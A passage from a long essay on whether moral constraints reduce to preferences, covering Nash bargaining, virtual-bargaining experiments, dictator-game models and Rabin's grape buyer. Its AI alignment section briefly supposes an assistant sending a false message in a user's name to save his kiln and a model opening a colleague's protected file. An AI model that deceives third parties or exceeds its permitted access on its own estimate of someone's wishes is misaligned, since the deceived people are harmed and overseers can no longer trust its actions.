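A utilitarian who added up the gains would choose the weekday schedule. The mathematician John Nash argued in 1950 that rational bargainers would choose the arrangement with the highest *product* of gains, which is the alternating schedule. (Nash also let bargainers gamble between arrangements. The best gamble here gives a one-in-six chance of the weekday schedule and raises the product only to about 20.2, so we can ignore it.)

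The product suits von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities because their scale is arbitrary. If we double all Leo's numbers, the sums become 12 and 13, so the utilitarian switches to the alternating schedule although nothing about the potters has changed. The products become 32 and 40, so the alternating schedule still wins. We can therefore calculate the agreement without knowing whether a unit of Priya's utility matters as much as a unit of Leo's.

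Levine and colleagues think the product is also closer to what people consider fair. In their example, two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to one of them and $2 to the other. Giving all ten to the second person yields the highest total, $20, but the first person is unlikely to agree. The product is highest when each person gets five.

No fixed set of weights can reproduce this. A weighted total is higher for the alternating kiln schedule only if Leo's gains count more than 1.5 times as much as Priya's. Suppose they also share a market stall, and the possible gains are 2 for Priya and 8 for Leo, or 4 for Priya and 5 for Leo. The product is higher for the second arrangement, but a weighted total is higher only if Leo's gains count less than two-thirds as much as Priya's.

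Levine and colleagues note that people change their weights in this way. A kindergarten teacher gives far more weight to his pupils' needs than to his parents' during the school day, and does the reverse when he visits them over the holidays. This makes sense if the weights stand in for agreements about particular roles.

If the no-agreement point stays fixed, the product gives each arrangement a fixed score, so removing one that wasn't chosen never changes the choice. Bargainers who follow Nash therefore satisfy the consistency condition that Sen's polite guest violated. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession can violate it. With only two schedules, the principle selects the alternating one. If we add a third that gives Priya 20 and Leo 0.5, her maximum claim rises, and the principle selects the weekday schedule instead. So the parties' utilities determine what they would agree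 to only once we also choose a theory of bargaining.

The answer also changes with the no-agreement point. Suppose another potter offers Priya a kiln on terms worth 4 to her. Her gains from sharing with Leo fall to 4 and 1, the products become 8 and 4, and they agree on the weekday schedule instead. Leo gets less because Priya needs him less, and this same feature of bargaining left the sick unprotected in Gauthier's theory.

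### Knowing the agreement and respecting it

Suppose that Leo is unreachable and Priya has to set the schedule herself. She works out that they would have agreed to alternate. She would still gain 3 more from the weekday schedule, and the calculation doesn't stop her from choosing it, just as it wouldn't stop a swindler who used it to find out how much he was taking.

There are therefore two ways to try to reduce a constraint to preferences. One is to compute from people's utilities what they would agree to. The other is to treat the agent's respect for that agreement as a preference of her own. Computing the agreement doesn't show whether her respect for it is a preference, because the result can enter her decision in different ways.

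Priya might add 4 to the utility of whichever schedule they would have agreed on. Alternating is then worth 5 + 4 = 9 to her and the weekday schedule is worth 8, so she alternates. Or she might rule out any schedule they would not have agreed on, which also leads her to alternate.

The bonus and the filter lead to different choices when the stakes rise, as the two models of Marta's promise do. If a large order raises Priya's gain from the weekday schedule to 9.5, the product is 19 for that schedule and 20 for alternating, so they would still have agreed to alternate. With the bonus she now picks the weekday schedule, and with the filter she still alternates. She makes the same calculation from the same utilities in both cases but uses the result differently.

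A moral concern can also be a preference even when nobody can calculate its value from people's utilities. Dana's desire to act justifiably, which had its own term, J, was such a preference.

### Painting the neighbour's house

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested virtual bargaining with a story that participants were unlikely to have an opinion about already. A rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to the property of Hank's neighbour. The offers ranged from $100 to $1 million, and in a further version the stranger threatened to kill Hank's son. Each of 360 participants saw one version and judged ten acts, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Another 100 people estimated the smallest payment an owner would accept for each kind of damage.

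Most participants (59.7 per cent) called every act they were asked about unacceptable. The others were more likely to accept an act when the stranger offered more, and less likely when an owner would want more compensation. When asked how much Hank owed his neighbour if he went ahead, many said half the money. Another group of answers tracked the compensation an owner would demand, at least when the offer was large enough to cover it.

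Levine and colleagues designed a second experiment to test whether these participants simply thought Hank should care about his neighbour's welfare, which would be an ordinary preference. Hank reads that a stranger, Carol, has had her house repainted by mistake. He is then offered $1 million to paint the house of another stranger, Steve. If Hank cares equally about strangers, he has as much reason to pay Carol as Steve, but he has a special reason to pay Steve if he needs to make the deal acceptable to the owner.

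Of the 163 participants who passed the checks, 42.3 per cent said Hank should accept and give money only to Steve, and 41.7 per cent said he should refuse. About 10 per cent said he should pay both Steve and Carol, and none said he should pay only Carol. Only 1.8 per cent said he should accept and give the money to charity, which would probably do the most good.

This is strong evidence against explaining the judgements by a general concern for other people's welfare, but it doesn't rule out every preference. A utility function with a term for Hank sharing his profit with anyone whose property he uses would fit the answers. The experiment also doesn't show that participants imagined a negotiation, because the rule "make good the damage you cause" would also favour Steve over Carol. That rule can't explain why many people in the first experiment said Hank owed half of $1 million for a coat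 of paint, but the common norm of splitting windfalls evenly could.

A third experiment tested whether it matters who the neighbour is. Some participants read that he was reasonable and would probably agree to a deal that left him better off, while others read that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse. The difference between the two groups' choices was only marginally significant in the first sample of 145 people, so Levine and colleagues repeated the study with 582. In the combined data, participants were clearly more likely to choose painting the house and sharing the money when the neighbour was reasonable. They seem to have considered what this particular man would accept, whereas Scanlon would ask whether anyone in his position could reasonably refuse.

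All three experiments asked what would be morally acceptable or what Hank owed. A participant could say that Hank owes half but keep everything if they were in his place. *Contractualist Concerns Shape Moral Decisions and Moral Judgments* (Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun, 2022) came closer to testing conduct. Its five experiments, with 3,636 participants in total, included a game with incentives for the players' decisions, designed to separate concern for agreement from concern for rules or consequences. Agreement, consent and mutual interests strongly influenced what people chose. But a player who respects an agreement when it means giving up a certain amount could be using either a bonus or a filter. Distinguishing the two would require raising that amount, as the large order did for Priya.

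The calculation also depends on a moral assumption about what Hank may do without his neighbour's agreement. Suppose the least the neighbour would accept for a blue house is $20,000. With $1 million on offer, that leaves $980,000 to share. If each extra dollar is worth the same to them however much they have, the product of their gains is highest when each gains $490,000, so the neighbour receives $510,000 in all. This assumes that Hank leaves the house alone if they don't agree. If he could paint it anyway, he would have $1 million without an agreement and no reason to pay for one.

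The neighbour can sell his consent only because Hank is not allowed to paint the house without it. The calculation takes this moral constraint as given. Levine and colleagues say that their account of bargaining assumes people can walk away without interference, and they leave open how far it applies under coercion. Deriving property rights from an earlier agreement would require saying what the parties were entitled to before that agreement.

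### Objections from the commentaries

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory in 2026. Several address whether a moral agreement can be computed from ordinary preferences.

Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, object that the theory fails to distinguish two kinds of contract. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, classifies the theories of Hobbes and Gauthier as based on self-interest, and those of Kant, Rawls and Scanlon as based on equal respect. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue that explaining people's judgements about unequal parties requires standards of fairness and justification that go beyond strategic self-interest.

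Suppose a worker accepts a very low wage in terrible conditions because the alternative is hunger. She and her employer both gain, and Nash's formula predicts a bargain that favours the employer. Many people still think the employer wrongs her. We could adjust the calculation by giving her a better no-agreement point than she has, or by excluding exploitative terms before the bargaining begins. Either change might fit people's judgements better, but we would have to decide what she is owed before calculating the bargain.

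Levine and colleagues accept that a straightforward bargaining theory does not explain cases like this. They suggest that the belief in equal rights may come from rules that people first reached by agreement and then applied to everyone. That may be how the belief arose, but it would not make equal rights the result of the bargain that this worker and this employer would strike.

Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, likewise say that a complete theory must consider whether the existing distribution of resources and power is just. They also cite evidence that when a procedure is fair, people accept outcomes they would otherwise reject. Leo might accept the weekday schedule if it came from a fair draw but resent it if Priya imposed it. The table of gains from kiln time would then not be enough to compute the agreement, and we would have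 to include the procedure in the description of the outcome.

Mullen and Bauman's other main objection concerns imagined bargaining. Negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how much others will agree with them. If Priya imagines Leo's side of the conversation, she may well conclude that he is happy with weekends, and so respect an agreement he would never have made. The theory allows for mistakes about other people, but they say it doesn't explain why the mistakes favor the person doing the imagining. This bias is also a practical argument for rules, since a rule like "take turns" is harder to interpret in one's own favor.

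Some commentators doubt that people simulate bargains. Anyone who has learned to split windfalls evenly can reach the bargaining answer for Hank without imagining what the neighbour would say. Levine and colleagues can count this as a remembered result of earlier bargains. But if simulated bargains, precedents and rules all count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to say which judgements would count against it. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, add that other moral theories can also be combined with the idea of limited resources. For example, rules might be a way to approximate the best consequences with less computation. To support the contractualist version, experiments need cases like Steve and Carol's, where aiming for agreement and aiming for the best consequences give different answers.

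Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, raises the problem of those who can't take part. A hen can't make offers, and people who don't exist yet can't walk away from a deal. We could appoint trustees and include each of them in the product, but we can't determine from the parties' utilities who should get a trustee.

Levine, Chater and colleagues reply in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* that the commentaries help clarify the theory's limits, and they revise it in response. They never claimed that it covers everything. The original article leaves out the condemnation of victimless acts and the sense of duty to one's children, which they think probably did not arise from reasoning about agreements. The theory can still explain a good deal of moral judgement, but these limits weaken its support for the claim that moral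 constraints in general can be computed from preferences.

### Agreements and norms for AI systems

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, extend the theory to AI systems, which also have to act among people with conflicting aims and can't consult everyone. They propose that a system choose whichever method of decision, such as following a rule or simulating a bargain, has the highest value of

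expected product of everyone's gains − cost of using the method.

Here the agreement becomes something for the agent to maximise, but this is a design choice. The designers could instead have used the computed agreement to filter the agent's acts.

The formula still needs a filter. An arrangement that cost Priya 5 and Leo 4 would score (−5) × (−4) = 20, the same as the alternating schedule. Levine and colleagues define a contract as something that leaves each party better off, and the system has to use this condition to exclude the harmful arrangement before it compares products. Subtracting a cost also makes the scale of utility matter again. If we double Leo's numbers, the product doubles but the cost doesn't, so the system would spend more effort on the same decision.

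An experiment tested the idea on four language models, using 240 cases such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file. Models prompted to follow rules did well in easy cases but badly when breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Those prompted to simulate bargaining got nearly every case right but gave the longest answers. Those prompted to choose between the methods fell in between. The experiment used the contractualist standard to define the correct answers, so the results show that models can apply that standard, not that it is the right one.

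Tan Zhi-Xuan, who worked on that paper, had earlier argued for keeping norms separate from preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), written with other colleagues. It criticises building AI systems to satisfy preferences learned from people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable. They want an AI system to follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people affected have negotiated. An assistant that handles Priya's bookings would follow norms for assistants, which might forbid it to deceive Leo however much Priya wanted the weekdays.

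The best objection is that the norms people negotiate still depend on their preferences. Priya and Leo will each favour standards that serve their own ends, so anyone predicting the result has to know what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this. Preferences may help determine which norm people agree on without the assistant weighing them when it applies the norm, just as Priya could calculate the agreement from utilities and then use it as a filter.

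That answer works as long as the norm covers the case. If Leo's kiln catches fire while he is away, and the assistant can save it only by sending the fire brigade a false message in his name, the assistant has to judge whether he would want an exception. It then has to estimate his preferences after all, and it needs a further norm about how sure it must be before acting on that estimate.

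## Sharing money in the dictator game: moral terms in economists' utility functions

Marta's penalty of 500 for breaking her word and Priya's bonus of 4 for respecting an agreement were invented. Behavioural economists have tried to estimate such terms from what people do with real money, most often in the dictator game. An experimenter gives one person, the dictator, a sum such as $10 to divide with a stranger, who has no say in the split. They play once and anonymously, so the dictator has nothing to gain by being generous.

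Many dictators give some money away, though a dictator who cared only about her own money would keep all of it. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) report in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* that the gifts tend to cluster at nothing and half of the money.

### Caring about the other person's payoff

Economists first explained the gifts by putting the stranger's money into the dictator's utility function. In a well-known version from 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt assume that people dislike unequal payoffs. For a dictator who ends up with at least as much as the stranger, utility is

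own money − β × (own money − stranger's money),

where β is how much she dislikes being ahead. (Another term covers being behind.) If β is 0.6, keeping all $10 is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and splitting it equally is worth 5, so she splits it. If β is 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6 and she keeps it. Because the formula is linear, she gives an amount between nothing and half only if β is exactly 0.5 and she is indifferent. The model therefore explains the two clusters, though not the gifts of $2 or $3 that some people make.

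A dictator with what economists call social preferences ranks outcomes by how much money each person has and doesn't care how they came to have it. These preferences therefore include no moral constraint.

### The same payoffs, different choices

In several experiments, people's choices changed even though the payoffs they were choosing between did not. The economist John List let dictators give a stranger up to $5. About 70 per cent gave something, and $2.50 was a popular amount. He then let other dictators also *take* $1 from the stranger. Only 20 per cent took it, but $2.50 was no longer popular and the most common choice was to give nothing. This suggests that some people who would give when they can't take would rather give nothing when they can. Like Sen's polite guest, they violate contraction consistency, so no ranking of the payoffs fits both choices.

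Other dictators could leave with the full $10 without playing, and then the stranger never learned that there had been a game. Many who would otherwise have shared left, and in a similar experiment some paid $1 to leave. (People also avoid learning whether their choices harm anyone.) A defender of social preferences could say that leaving has a different outcome from playing and giving nothing, because a stranger who doesn't know about the game can't be disappointed.

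That reply doesn't help with experiments on lying. Uri Gneezy found that people were less willing to choose a division of money if they had to lie to bring it about. In later versions the lie would have benefited both players equally, so anyone with social preferences should have told it, but a significant proportion told the truth.

Even the wording of the instructions can affect people's choices. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can turn it down, which leaves both with nothing. Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues found that people turned down offers more readily when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". Participants also tended to judge reducing someone's payoff morally worse than rejecting an offer, although the two phrases described the same act.

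Capraro and colleagues add that a different decision rule, such as minimising regret, would not explain these results either, as long as utility depends only on the payoffs.

### A term for the act

Economists have responded by adding a term for the act itself. Steven Levitt and John List proposed the formula

u(a) = v(π(a)) + m(a),

where π(a) is the money the agent gets from act a, v is the value of that money to her, and m(a) is the act's moral cost or benefit. As Capraro and Perc (2021), in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences*, explain, m depends mainly on whether anyone is watching, whether the act harms others, and whether it accords with social norms or the law.

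Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, replace m(a) with γN(a). N(a) is how appropriate people collectively consider the act, from −1 to 1, and γ is how much the agent cares about that. Capraro and Perc use the agent's own standards instead:

u(a) = v(π(a)) + μP(a).

P(a) is how right she personally thinks the act is, and μ is how much she cares about doing what she thinks right.

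Suppose Ruth and Paul each have $10 to divide with a stranger, and their v is the number of dollars they keep. They agree about which divisions are right, but μ is 4 for Ruth and 2 for Paul.

| | Money kept | P | Ruth's utility | Paul's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives nothing | 10 | −0.8 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Gives $2 | 8 | −0.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Gives $5 | 5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | 6.8 |

Ruth gives half and Paul gives nothing, although he thinks this is wrong. If they could also take $1 from the stranger, giving nothing might look less bad to Ruth by comparison. If she then rated it at −0.3, it would be worth 10 − 1.2 = 8.8 to her, more than the 8.6 she gets from giving half. Taking the dollar, which she rates at −0.9, would be worth only 11 − 3.6 = 7.4. So she would give nothing and take nothing, like many of List's dictators.

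The formula fits both of Ruth's choices only because P changed. Someone who knew her μ and her ratings for the original game could not have predicted her second choice without asking her to rate the acts again. As with any finite penalty, high enough stakes would outweigh her moral concern.

### Measuring the norm separately from the choice

If economists infer a term like m(a) from the choices it is meant to explain, it explains them no better than the "taste for tipping" that Isaac criticised. Vanberg points out in *Rational Choice, Preferences over Actions and Rule-Following Behavior* that such an explanation can be tested only when there is separate evidence of what the person prefers.

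Krupka and Weber obtained such evidence by asking one group to rate acts and watching a different group choose. The 199 raters read about a dictator game and rated each possible act on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earned a bonus of $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen act matched the most common rating in their session. To earn the bonus, a rater therefore had to report what she thought others would say, even if she disagreed.

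Some raters read about a standard game in which the dictator starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. Others read about a "bully" game in which both start with $5 and the dictator can give or take up to $5. The possible final payoffs are the same, but a dictator who wants to end up with $8 has to give $2 in the standard game and take $3 in the bully game.

| Final payoffs (dictator, stranger) | Mean rating, standard game | Mean rating, bully game |
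|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Raters thought worse of every division that favoured the dictator in the bully game than in the standard game, and the difference was larger for moderately selfish divisions than for taking everything. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that more dictators would choose equality in the bully game, and that those who didn't would be more likely to take everything, since leaving the stranger a few dollars improves the rating less than it does in the standard game.

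They tested these predictions on 106 other people playing for real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17 per cent chose an equal split in the standard game and 37 per cent in the bully game. Of those who left the stranger with less than half, 40 per cent left nothing in the standard game and 52 per cent in the bully game. Both differences were statistically significant.

Krupka and Weber then estimated how much money people would give up to do something "very appropriate" instead of something "very inappropriate". They got $5.66 in their own experiment and about $5 when they pooled it with two earlier ones, including List's. Weights estimated from their experiment alone also predicted the main changes in the other two. The ratings help explain why so many dictators took the exit. Raters scored leaving with the $10 at −0.07, compared with −0.80 for playing and keeping the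 $10.

The moral term in this model can be tested, because the ratings could have failed to predict the dictators' choices. The raters weren't simply guessing how people would behave, since they overwhelmingly rated the equal split best and most dictators didn't choose it. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found that dictators, recipients and uninvolved people gave similar ratings, so the norms don't seem to be excuses invented by those who profit from them. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, applied the method to tipping and punctuality, for which norms are known to differ between countries.

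The evidence about the bully game is mixed. Capraro and colleagues list several other experiments in which describing the choice as taking did not make people more generous. The estimated price of propriety also varied. It was only $2.67 in List's experiment, where dictators had about half as much to divide, and Krupka and Weber expect much higher stakes to require different weights. So a person's γ may not be stable enough for an economist to carry it over from a $10 game to a $10,000 one.

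Capraro and Perc think personal norms explain more than social ones, because nobody is watching an anonymous dictator. They cite an experiment by Arthur Schram and Gary Charness in which advice about what others approve of made dictators more generous only if their choices were public. But personal norms are harder to measure. Experimenters can't reward people for reporting their own moral views accurately, since there is nothing to check the reports against. Asking people for their moral views can also change the behaviour that the answers are meant to predict. In one study that Capraro and Perc describe, people who first had to state what they thought was morally right gave 44 per cent more to charity.

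### Vanberg's objection

Vanberg accepts that moral concerns influence what people do, but he argues that economists can't add them to the utility function and still claim to be using the theory of rational choice.

On his account, the purpose of that theory is to explain acts by their expected consequences alone. An act is a means, and a person can prefer one act to another only because she prefers its expected consequences. This allows for altruism. If Ruth wants the stranger to have more money, she has a preference about an outcome, and giving is her means to it.

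Vanberg argues that the term "preferences for fairness" is ambiguous. Fehr sometimes describes these preferences as a concern about how much money other people get, which fits the theory. Elsewhere he describes them as a predisposition to reward people who follow norms and punish those who break them. Someone with a predisposition acts a certain way in a certain type of situation, for reasons that don't depend on the outcome in the particular case, and Vanberg considers this following a rule. Economists who put the predisposition into a utility function have switched to a different theory without noticing.

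An economist might reply that breaking a rule makes people feel guilty, and that guilt is a consequence like any other. Vanberg agrees that people sometimes weigh a bad conscience against a gain. But he thinks the point of having a rule is that one usually doesn't make this calculation, so someone who does has stopped following the rule and begun to decide case by case.

His alternative theory also explains behaviour by its advantages, but these are the advantages of following a rule rather than of a single act. People acquire dispositions by learning from their own and others' experience which ways of behaving tend to turn out well. He follows Friedrich Hayek, who argued that we rely on rules because we know too little about our circumstances to judge each case on its merits. Ronald Heiner made the argument more precise. An agent who never made mistakes would do best to decide each case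 separately, but one who often misjudges may do better overall by following a rule, even if the rule is sometimes wrong.

Vanberg also uses this to respond to the dispute between Sen and Pettit about commitment. He agrees with Pettit that a person can hardly act on goals that aren't her own, but suggests that Sen's committed person is following a rule of conduct, which doesn't require her to adopt anyone else's goal.

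The objection succeeds against economists who say they explain acts only by consequences, but it is weaker against utility functions as such. Krupka and Weber's function assigns numbers to acts, which is mathematically sound. If Ruth can rank the possible gifts completely and transitively, numbers can represent her ranking, whether it reflects the stranger's income or the propriety of giving. Tippit's *Modeling exogenous moral norms* (2014) reviews several models of rule-based norms that keep the basic elements of economists' model of choice. Vanberg could reasonably call this a new theory under an old name, but the utility function would still represent a preference over acts.

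The remaining disagreement is about psychology. In Krupka and Weber's model, every dictator weighs propriety against money, while Vanberg's rule-follower does not weigh them at all. Krupka and Weber's estimate of about $5 doesn't show which account is right, because it describes a whole group. If some dictators always shared equally and the rest always kept everything, the estimated weight on propriety could still be positive, even though nobody had weighed anything. Capraro and Perc report that people who obey rules in a task that affects nobody else also give more as dictators, which favours Vanberg's account. The sensitivity to wording may favour it too, since a person follows a rule only when she thinks she is in the type of situation it covers.

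### Decisions that may never take effect

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, devised a test for people who weigh the act against its consequences. The dictator writes down how much to give and seals the note in an envelope. With a probability she knows in advance, the experimenter opens the envelope and carries out her decision. Otherwise he shreds it unopened, and the recipient gets a fixed amount regardless of what she wrote.

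Someone who cares only about consequences should choose the gift that would be best if the envelope is opened, because her decision has no consequences if it is shredded. A lower chance of its being opened reduces the expected cost of giving and the expected benefit to the recipient by the same proportion, so the best gift is the same at a probability of 1 per cent as at 100 per cent. This holds for selfish people, altruists and people who dislike inequality. The proof doesn't assume that they maximise expected utility, only that they prefer a gamble whenever it improves their chances of getting outcomes they like better, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

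Someone who cares only about duty doesn't change her decision either. Chen and Schonger model her with lexical priority, as Dreier suggested for Vera, so she considers consequences only when choosing among the decisions that best fulfil her duty. The probability doesn't affect what her duty is or, by the previous argument, which of those decisions she chooses.

A person who trades money off against duty may change her decision when it is less likely to take effect. Paul, with his μ of 2, gives nothing when his choice is certain to take effect. Suppose the chance falls to one half. The money at stake counts for half as much, but he writes the note either way, so the moral term keeps its full size. If we leave out the fixed payment, which is the same whatever he writes, giving nothing is now worth 5 − 1.6 = 3.4 and giving half is worth 2.5 + 1.8 = 4.3, so he gives half. In general, if duty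 requires more than a person would otherwise give, and the two concerns add up as they do here, she will give the same or more as her decision becomes less likely to matter. With more complicated utility functions, she can give less.

In a laboratory in Zurich, Chen and Schonger gave most participants 20 Swiss francs to divide between themselves and Doctors Without Borders. Participants put their decisions in envelopes, which had either a 15 in 16 or a 3 in 16 chance of being opened. On average, people gave 25 per cent of the money when the chance was high and 38 per cent when it was low. But only 71 of the 264 participants had their envelopes opened, and the other decisions were shredded. With so few observations, the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level in the main analysis, though a comparison of medians was significant at the 5 per cent level.

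In a larger online experiment, 902 participants could each share 50 cents with the Red Cross. The average gift rose from 18 per cent when the decision was certain to take effect to 27 per cent when the chance was 1 per cent. The increase was significant at the 5 per cent level, but the probability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in what people gave. The online decisions were not shredded, so participants knew that the researchers would see them.

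People might also have changed their gifts for reasons unrelated to duty, such as wanting the charity to have a certain expected income. Someone with that aim would give more when the envelope was likely to be shredded if the charity then got nothing, but less if it then got the whole sum. In Zurich, gifts rose in both cases, from 28 to 40 per cent when the charity would otherwise get nothing and from 20 to 34 per cent when it would otherwise get everything. This is good evidence against that explanation.

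Another possibility is that people don't bother to think about a decision that will probably be shredded, and fall back on a generous rule of thumb. If so, they should decide faster when their decision is less likely to be used. In Zurich they took about the same time at both probabilities. The online timing data cover only the whole session, but they don't show the expected pattern either.

Self-image is harder to exclude. A participant may want to think of herself as generous, and she can do so at almost no expected cost when her decision has only a 1 per cent chance of being carried out. She will still remember what she wrote after the note is shredded. Chen and Schonger define self-image as distinct from duty because it concerns the ego and often has long-term effects, but their experiments don't separate the two motives. Paul's moral term could equally represent the pleasure of having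 written down a large number.

If the shift does come from duty, it counts against the strongest form of Vanberg's view, because a person who strictly followed a rule about sharing would have written the same amount at every probability. Chen and Schonger considered representing duty as a limit on the available options, as Nozick does, but decided to treat it as part of preferences. Their reasons were that nobody can observe an internal limit the way they can observe a budget, and that a duty people trade off against other things can't be an inviolable limit.

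But the test detects only people who make such trade-offs. It can't identify them individually, because each participant saw only one probability. A participant who would write down half at every probability might be obeying an absolute duty to share, or might just dislike unequal payoffs.

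## Rabin's grape buyer: avoiding information about harm

A person's choices may not reveal whether she is obeying a duty or satisfying a preference. The economist Matthew Rabin suggested looking at what she decides to find out before she chooses. In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995), he gives the example of a shopper who boycotts grapes because she believes that growers exploit farm workers. To an economist, this may look just like avoiding grapes because they taste bad. But shoppers always want to know whether food will taste good, and they are often less keen to know whether producing it hurt anyone. Rabin explains this difference by saying that people "pursue preferences" but "seek to circumvent constraints".

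### Two shoppers and a leaflet

Suppose Petra and Cora each get 0.4 units of pleasure from a bunch of grapes, on a scale where harm to the workers counts as 1. Each thinks that buying the grapes harms the workers with probability q.

Petra has a moral preference. Buying is worth 0.4 − q to her and not buying is worth 0, so she buys if q is at most 0.4.

Cora wants only her own pleasure, but under her moral constraint she may not buy if q is above a threshold y. If q is at or below y, she enjoys the full 0.4, subtracting nothing for the risk. When y is also 0.4, she buys in exactly the same cases as Petra, so an observer who knew both women's beliefs would predict the same purchases.

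Petra and Cora make the same choices only because Cora's threshold equals the pleasure she gets from better grapes. If better grapes gave each of them 0.6 in pleasure and Cora's threshold stayed at 0.4, Petra would buy when q is 0.5 and Cora wouldn't. Rabin sets the two numbers equal so that any remaining difference between the buyers must come from information.

Suppose a free leaflet by the till reveals for certain whether the grower exploits workers. Each shopper will buy the grapes if the leaflet clears the grower and leave them if it doesn't. The table gives the shoppers' expected utilities.

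| | Doesn't read | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| Petra, q = 0.3 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Cora, q = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Petra, q = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Cora, q = 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

When q is 0.3, Petra reads the leaflet but Cora avoids it, because Cora already has permission to buy and reading the leaflet could only remove that permission. When q is 0.5, neither would buy without more evidence, so both read the leaflet.

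Petra can't lose by reading, because she could ignore what she learned and do what she would have done anyway. The same is true of anyone who maximises expected utility over outcomes. So whatever utilities such a person assigns to "no grapes", "harmless grapes" and "harmful grapes", they will never prefer not to read. Cora can't ignore bad news, because once she has it, the constraint forbids her to buy.

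Rabin writes Cora's constraint as a utility function by subtracting 1 from the value of buying whenever q is above the threshold. This penalty resembles Marta's for breaking her word, but it depends on what Cora believes rather than on what happens to the workers. To fit it into the standard theory, we would have to redescribe outcomes so that eating grapes she thinks are probably harmless is a different outcome from eating grapes she knows are harmful.

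### Choosing the evidence

Cora and Petra also want different information at a q of 0.5. Suppose Cora can either read the leaflet or look for a label from a lenient inspector, who passes every good grower and two-thirds of the bad ones. Five-sixths of all growers get the label, and 40 per cent of those are bad. A label therefore lowers Cora's q to exactly 0.4, and she may buy the grapes. The label is worth 5/6 × 0.4 = 0.33 to her, compared with 0.2 for the leaflet, so she relies on the label and buys harmful grapes one time in three. The label is worth nothing to Petra, because at a q of 0.4 the risk cancels out her pleasure, so she reads the leaflet and never buys harmful grapes.

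Rabin proves that, whatever the available evidence costs, someone like Cora is always at least as likely to cause harm as someone like Petra. She isn't always more likely to buy the grapes, though. Suppose their pleasure and Cora's threshold are both 0.5, and q is slightly higher. A free report has a one-in-four chance of lowering q to just below 0.5, and a conclusive report costs 0.2. Petra pays for the conclusive report and buys the grapes about half the time, never causing harm. Cora takes the free report and buys them only a quarter of the time, but about half of her purchases cause harm.

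Rabin reissued the paper unrevised in 2019. The *European Economic Review* published a version in 2026 under a new title, *Moral constraints and self-serving beliefs*, which drops "preferences" and replaces "biases" with "beliefs". The word "beliefs" suits the 1995 model because Cora makes no errors of reasoning. She draws the correct conclusion from the label and is selective only about which evidence she looks at.

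The difference between the shoppers matters to anyone who wants to change their behavior. If the shop printed the leaflet's contents on every bunch, Petra would behave as before, since she would have read the leaflet anyway, but Cora would stop buying harmful grapes, even though the information had always been free. Offering Cora a wider choice of evidence can make her behave worse. Rabin even sees a case for dogma, since a religion that tells its followers to judge a beggar's need by one fixed sign may do more good than one that lets them consider whatever they notice, which may be mainly reasons not to give.

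The model is also a reason for caution about estimates from dictator games, such as Krupka and Weber's price of propriety. Experimenters usually make the consequences of each choice obvious. If people are like Cora, they will behave less morally outside the laboratory, where they have more control over what they know.

### A duty to find out

Rabin doubts one of his own assumptions, that people consciously think, "I could turn over this paper and find out whom I am hurting, but I'd rather not, so that I can go ahead." He thinks they more likely don't fully notice what they are doing. He cites an experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues in which participants read about a lawsuit and then negotiated a settlement for real money. Some knew before reading which side they would play, and others found out afterwards. Disputes cost far less in the second group. Those participants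 had formed a view of what was fair before they knew which view would benefit them, and they couldn't quickly revise it.

Suppose Cora does notice, and disapproves of avoiding evidence as much as she disapproves of harming workers. Rabin models this by adding a second rule, which requires her to gather as much evidence as Petra would before buying. When q is 0.3, she may no longer buy without reading the leaflet. Reading it is worth 0.28 and going without grapes is worth 0, so she reads it. Rabin proves that with this rule she gathers the same evidence as Petra and causes harm equally often. He admits that he built the result into the definition. It still shows that the two shoppers behave differently because Cora's original constraint doesn't cover avoiding evidence.

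Real people may fall somewhere in between. In an earlier draft, Rabin described an agent who feels obliged to look at the evidence in front of her, but not to find out whether there is more elsewhere. The law doesn't always require people to look for evidence either. Negligence law can hold a company responsible for deliberately avoiding evidence that its product is dangerous. But Rabin cites a 1995 report that American companies did not have to test every potentially harmful chemical their workers handled, though they had to tell the regulator about any danger they knew of. Under that rule, a company has the same reason as Cora to avoid finding out.

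### Leaving the button alone

The best-known experiment on avoiding such information is in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007). Each dictator chose between $6 and $5 for herself. In the open version, everyone knew that a stranger would get $1 if the dictator took $6 and $5 if she took $5, and 74 per cent of dictators took $5.

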